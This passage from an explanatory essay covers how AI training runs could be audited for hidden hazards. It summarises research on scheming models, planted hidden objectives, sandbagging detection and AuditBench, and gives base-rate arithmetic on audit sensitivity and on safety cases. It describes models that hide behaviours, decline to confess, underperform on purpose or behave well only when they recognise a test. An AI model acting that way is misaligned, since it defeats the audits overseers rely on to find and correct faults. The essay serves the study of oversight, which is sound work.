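| Before the run | Data, rewards, practice tasks, network connections | Lessons in cheating, or an open route to the internet |
| During the run | Intermediate versions, records of the model's attempts, the log of the developer's decisions | Misbehaviour that later training could hide |
| After the run | The final model | Misbehaviour that still shows |

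*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing only the final model is not enough. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A scheming final model could escape detection if it never visibly misbehaves and nobody can follow its reasoning, but an earlier version might have been less careful. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely. It plans to carry out training-run assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

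The developer's decisions matter because repeated corrections can hide a problem. Suppose a model writes that it intends to cheat, and the developer trains it on examples of more acceptable reasoning. After many rounds of this, the model may have learned to write acceptable reasoning while still cheating. The final model's reasoning would look clean, but an auditor could see from a log of the corrections how much the developer had trained it to look that way.

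Apollo suggests that developers start by testing intermediate versions with questions supplied by an outside auditor. Auditors could later examine data from a short stretch of training or from an old run, where a leak would matter less. Developers can protect large datasets by keeping them on their own machines, but valuable training methods have to be protected by confidentiality agreements, because an auditor who learns a method cannot forget it. Apollo doesn't expect these audits to delay releases, because auditors can work while training continues.

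### How many planted faults do auditors find?

Researchers can measure an audit's sensitivity by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. Samuel Marks and co-authors ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025, using a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how people rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With so few teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

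In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game that also included harmless models. A team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. It classified only one correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two underperforming ones. After receiving more powerful methods, it classified two correctly. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but the result shows that auditors can raise many false alarms as well as miss faults.

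Sheshadri and colleagues repeated such tests on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. For each behaviour they trained four versions of a model, 56 in all, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

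The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another AI model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and most tools made the agent do worse than with conversation alone.

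These figures could overstate or understate how well a real audit would do. The agent was told that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it could guess ten times. The planted behaviours may have been easier to find than ones that arise naturally. But the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model or a team of people might do better. Since every model in the set had planted behaviours, the study did not measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

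A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Suppose an audit would find 90% of hazards if models never recognised its tests. If they recognise half the tests and hide the hazard completely in those, the audit's sensitivity falls to 45% (these figures are invented). Reading the training data and reward rules avoids this problem, because they stay the same whether or not the model recognises a test.

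### How far to trust a clean result

Suppose 10% of the training runs in some class have a serious hazard, and an audit raises a false alarm for 5% of sound runs. The table shows average results for 1,000 runs at two levels of audit sensitivity. The percentages and sensitivities are invented.

| | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found | 50 | 90 |
| Hazards missed | 50 | 10 |
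| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Clean results | 905 | 865 |
| Chance of a hazard after an alarm | 53% | 67% |
| Chance of a hazard after a clean result | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Both audits are informative, but a clean result from the weaker one cuts the risk by only about half. If an audit's sensitivity were 22%, as on the hardest models in AuditBench, the risk after a clean result would still be 8.3%.

Relying on a weak audit can cancel its benefit. Suppose developers relax their safeguards after a clean result, and this doubles the harm from any hazard the audit missed. An audit with 50% sensitivity would miss 50 of 100 hazards, and those 50 would then do as much harm as all 100 would have done without an audit. An audit with 90% sensitivity would miss ten, which would do only as much harm as 20. A developer should therefore keep monitoring and isolating a model after a clean audit unless there is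 good evidence that the audit would have found a hazard.

Two clean results at 50% sensitivity would lower the risk to about 3% if the audits' errors were independent. But a model that has learned to hide a behaviour from one set of questions may hide it from another. An auditor who has already questioned the model would usually learn more by reading the training records than by asking more questions.

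### Checking runs at random

If auditors examine only large runs or suspicious data, developers may keep a run just under the threshold. Auditing a few other runs at random would discourage this and help measure the base rate.

But with few runs, the evidence would accumulate slowly. If auditors found nothing in 30 randomly chosen runs, and their audits never missed a hazard, the upper bound on the base rate would be 10% by the rule of three. If the audits missed half the hazards, the upper bound would be about 20%.

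Random checks also require knowing which runs exist. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system to help governments detect large runs that break agreed rules. Specialised AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and developers would keep records showing how each run had produced the model in the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales to stop anyone secretly building up a large supply.

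Inspectors could then check a random selection of chips. Suppose, as an invented example, that they check one chip in 2,000. A secret run on 10,000 chips would include five of the checked chips on average, and the chance that it included none would be less than 1%. A run on 100 chips would escape detection about 95% of the time. Such checks would be good at finding large undeclared runs, but a declared run that followed every rule could still produce a deceptive model, and inspectors would need to audit that run to find out.

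### Making the developer show that a run is safe

Under each of these arrangements, a run can continue unless an auditor finds a problem. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should instead have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and OpenAI would apply them to training as well as deployment.

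OpenAI had already done something similar in August, when it held back its largest run. It said it would first use smaller runs and tests to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing agreed levels of capability.

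A class rate is a better reason to require a safety case for every frontier run than to single out one run. If every run needs a safety case, the regulator doesn't have to explain why it chose a particular one. It also makes sense to ask developers for the evidence, since they have most of it. However, sound runs must wait too, and a developer with a good model may struggle to prove that it is good.

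Before a run starts, the evidence is limited to smaller runs, earlier models and tests of the computers that contain the model. Misbehaviour can increase from one version to the next, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also writes and reviews its own safety cases, although a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions. Zvi is unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully carrying it out would greatly improve on current practice.

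A base rate could help determine how much evidence a safety case needs. Suppose that 10% of comparable runs have a serious hazard, and that a regulator will allow a run only if the developer reduces the probability of such a hazard to 2% (both figures are invented). If the audit has a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result would be enough only if the audit catches at least about 83% of hazardous runs. In AuditBench, the best tool reached about that level only on the models easiest to audit, so the developer would usually need other evidence.
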